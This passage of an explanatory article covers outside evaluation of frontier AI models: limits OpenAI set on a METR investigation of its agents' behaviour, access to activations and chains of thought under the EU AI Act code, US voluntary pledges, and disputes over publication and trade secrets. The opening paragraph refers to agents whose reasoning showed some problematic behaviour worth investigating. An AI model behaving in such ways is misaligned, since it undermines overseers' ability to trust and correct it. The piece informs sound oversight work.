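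OpenAI also set limits on the investigation and its publication. METR agreed not to examine how the behaviour arose in training, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. METR's private report to OpenAI contained more than 100 raw excerpts from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed thirty in the public version, and METR paraphrased some of the others. METR states that OpenAI redacted nothing else important to the conclusions, except where the report notes it. It also acknowledges that its wish for companies to keep inviting outside investigators influenced some of its drafting and redaction decisions.

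### What laws and pledges require

The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them for systemic risks, and a code of practice sets out how. According to Apollo Research, Appendix 3.4 of the code includes activations, gradients, logits and chains of thought in the access that a developer's in-house evaluators should have "as appropriate". Under the code, outside evaluators should also have appropriate access, but it doesn't specify what that means in practice. Apollo Research wants the authorities to issue guidelines that define it. It also argues that relying on black-box tests could undermine the aims of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, but it doesn't claim that either law already entitles outsiders to access activations.

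In the United States, the companies' recent commitments are voluntary. In September 2026, executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a White House document promising to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). The auditor would assess safety practices, which doesn't necessarily involve looking inside a model.

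Anthropic has promised its embedded evaluators access comparable to an employee's, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. They could observe training, talk to staff, and examine how the company builds and deploys its models. This leaves open whether they could see activations, since an interpretability researcher presumably has very different access from a salesperson. The first evaluator is Faculty, part of Accenture, which also has a business partnership with Anthropic. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should not have other significant commercial dealings with the companies they assess.

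The companies and evaluators have also disagreed about who controls publication. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in September that evaluators should be able to publish their key findings without editorial control, and OpenAI made a similar promise days later. Yet Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the talks who said both companies were still seeking strict control as recently as 5 October. Anthropic replied that evaluators it has worked with before decide what to publish, but that it reserves the right to approve reports from new ones. OpenAI said it redacts confidential information but doesn't seek to approve the full text.

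The companies worry that evaluators could take trade secrets to a competitor. Reuters reports that one proposal is to stop evaluators from working inside two companies at the same time. Information that a company considers secret can also be necessary for judging a model's risks. This could easily happen with activations, because an evaluator who wants others to be able to assess a probe's result would have to publish at least how they trained the probe and which layer it reads, and the developer might consider both confidential.
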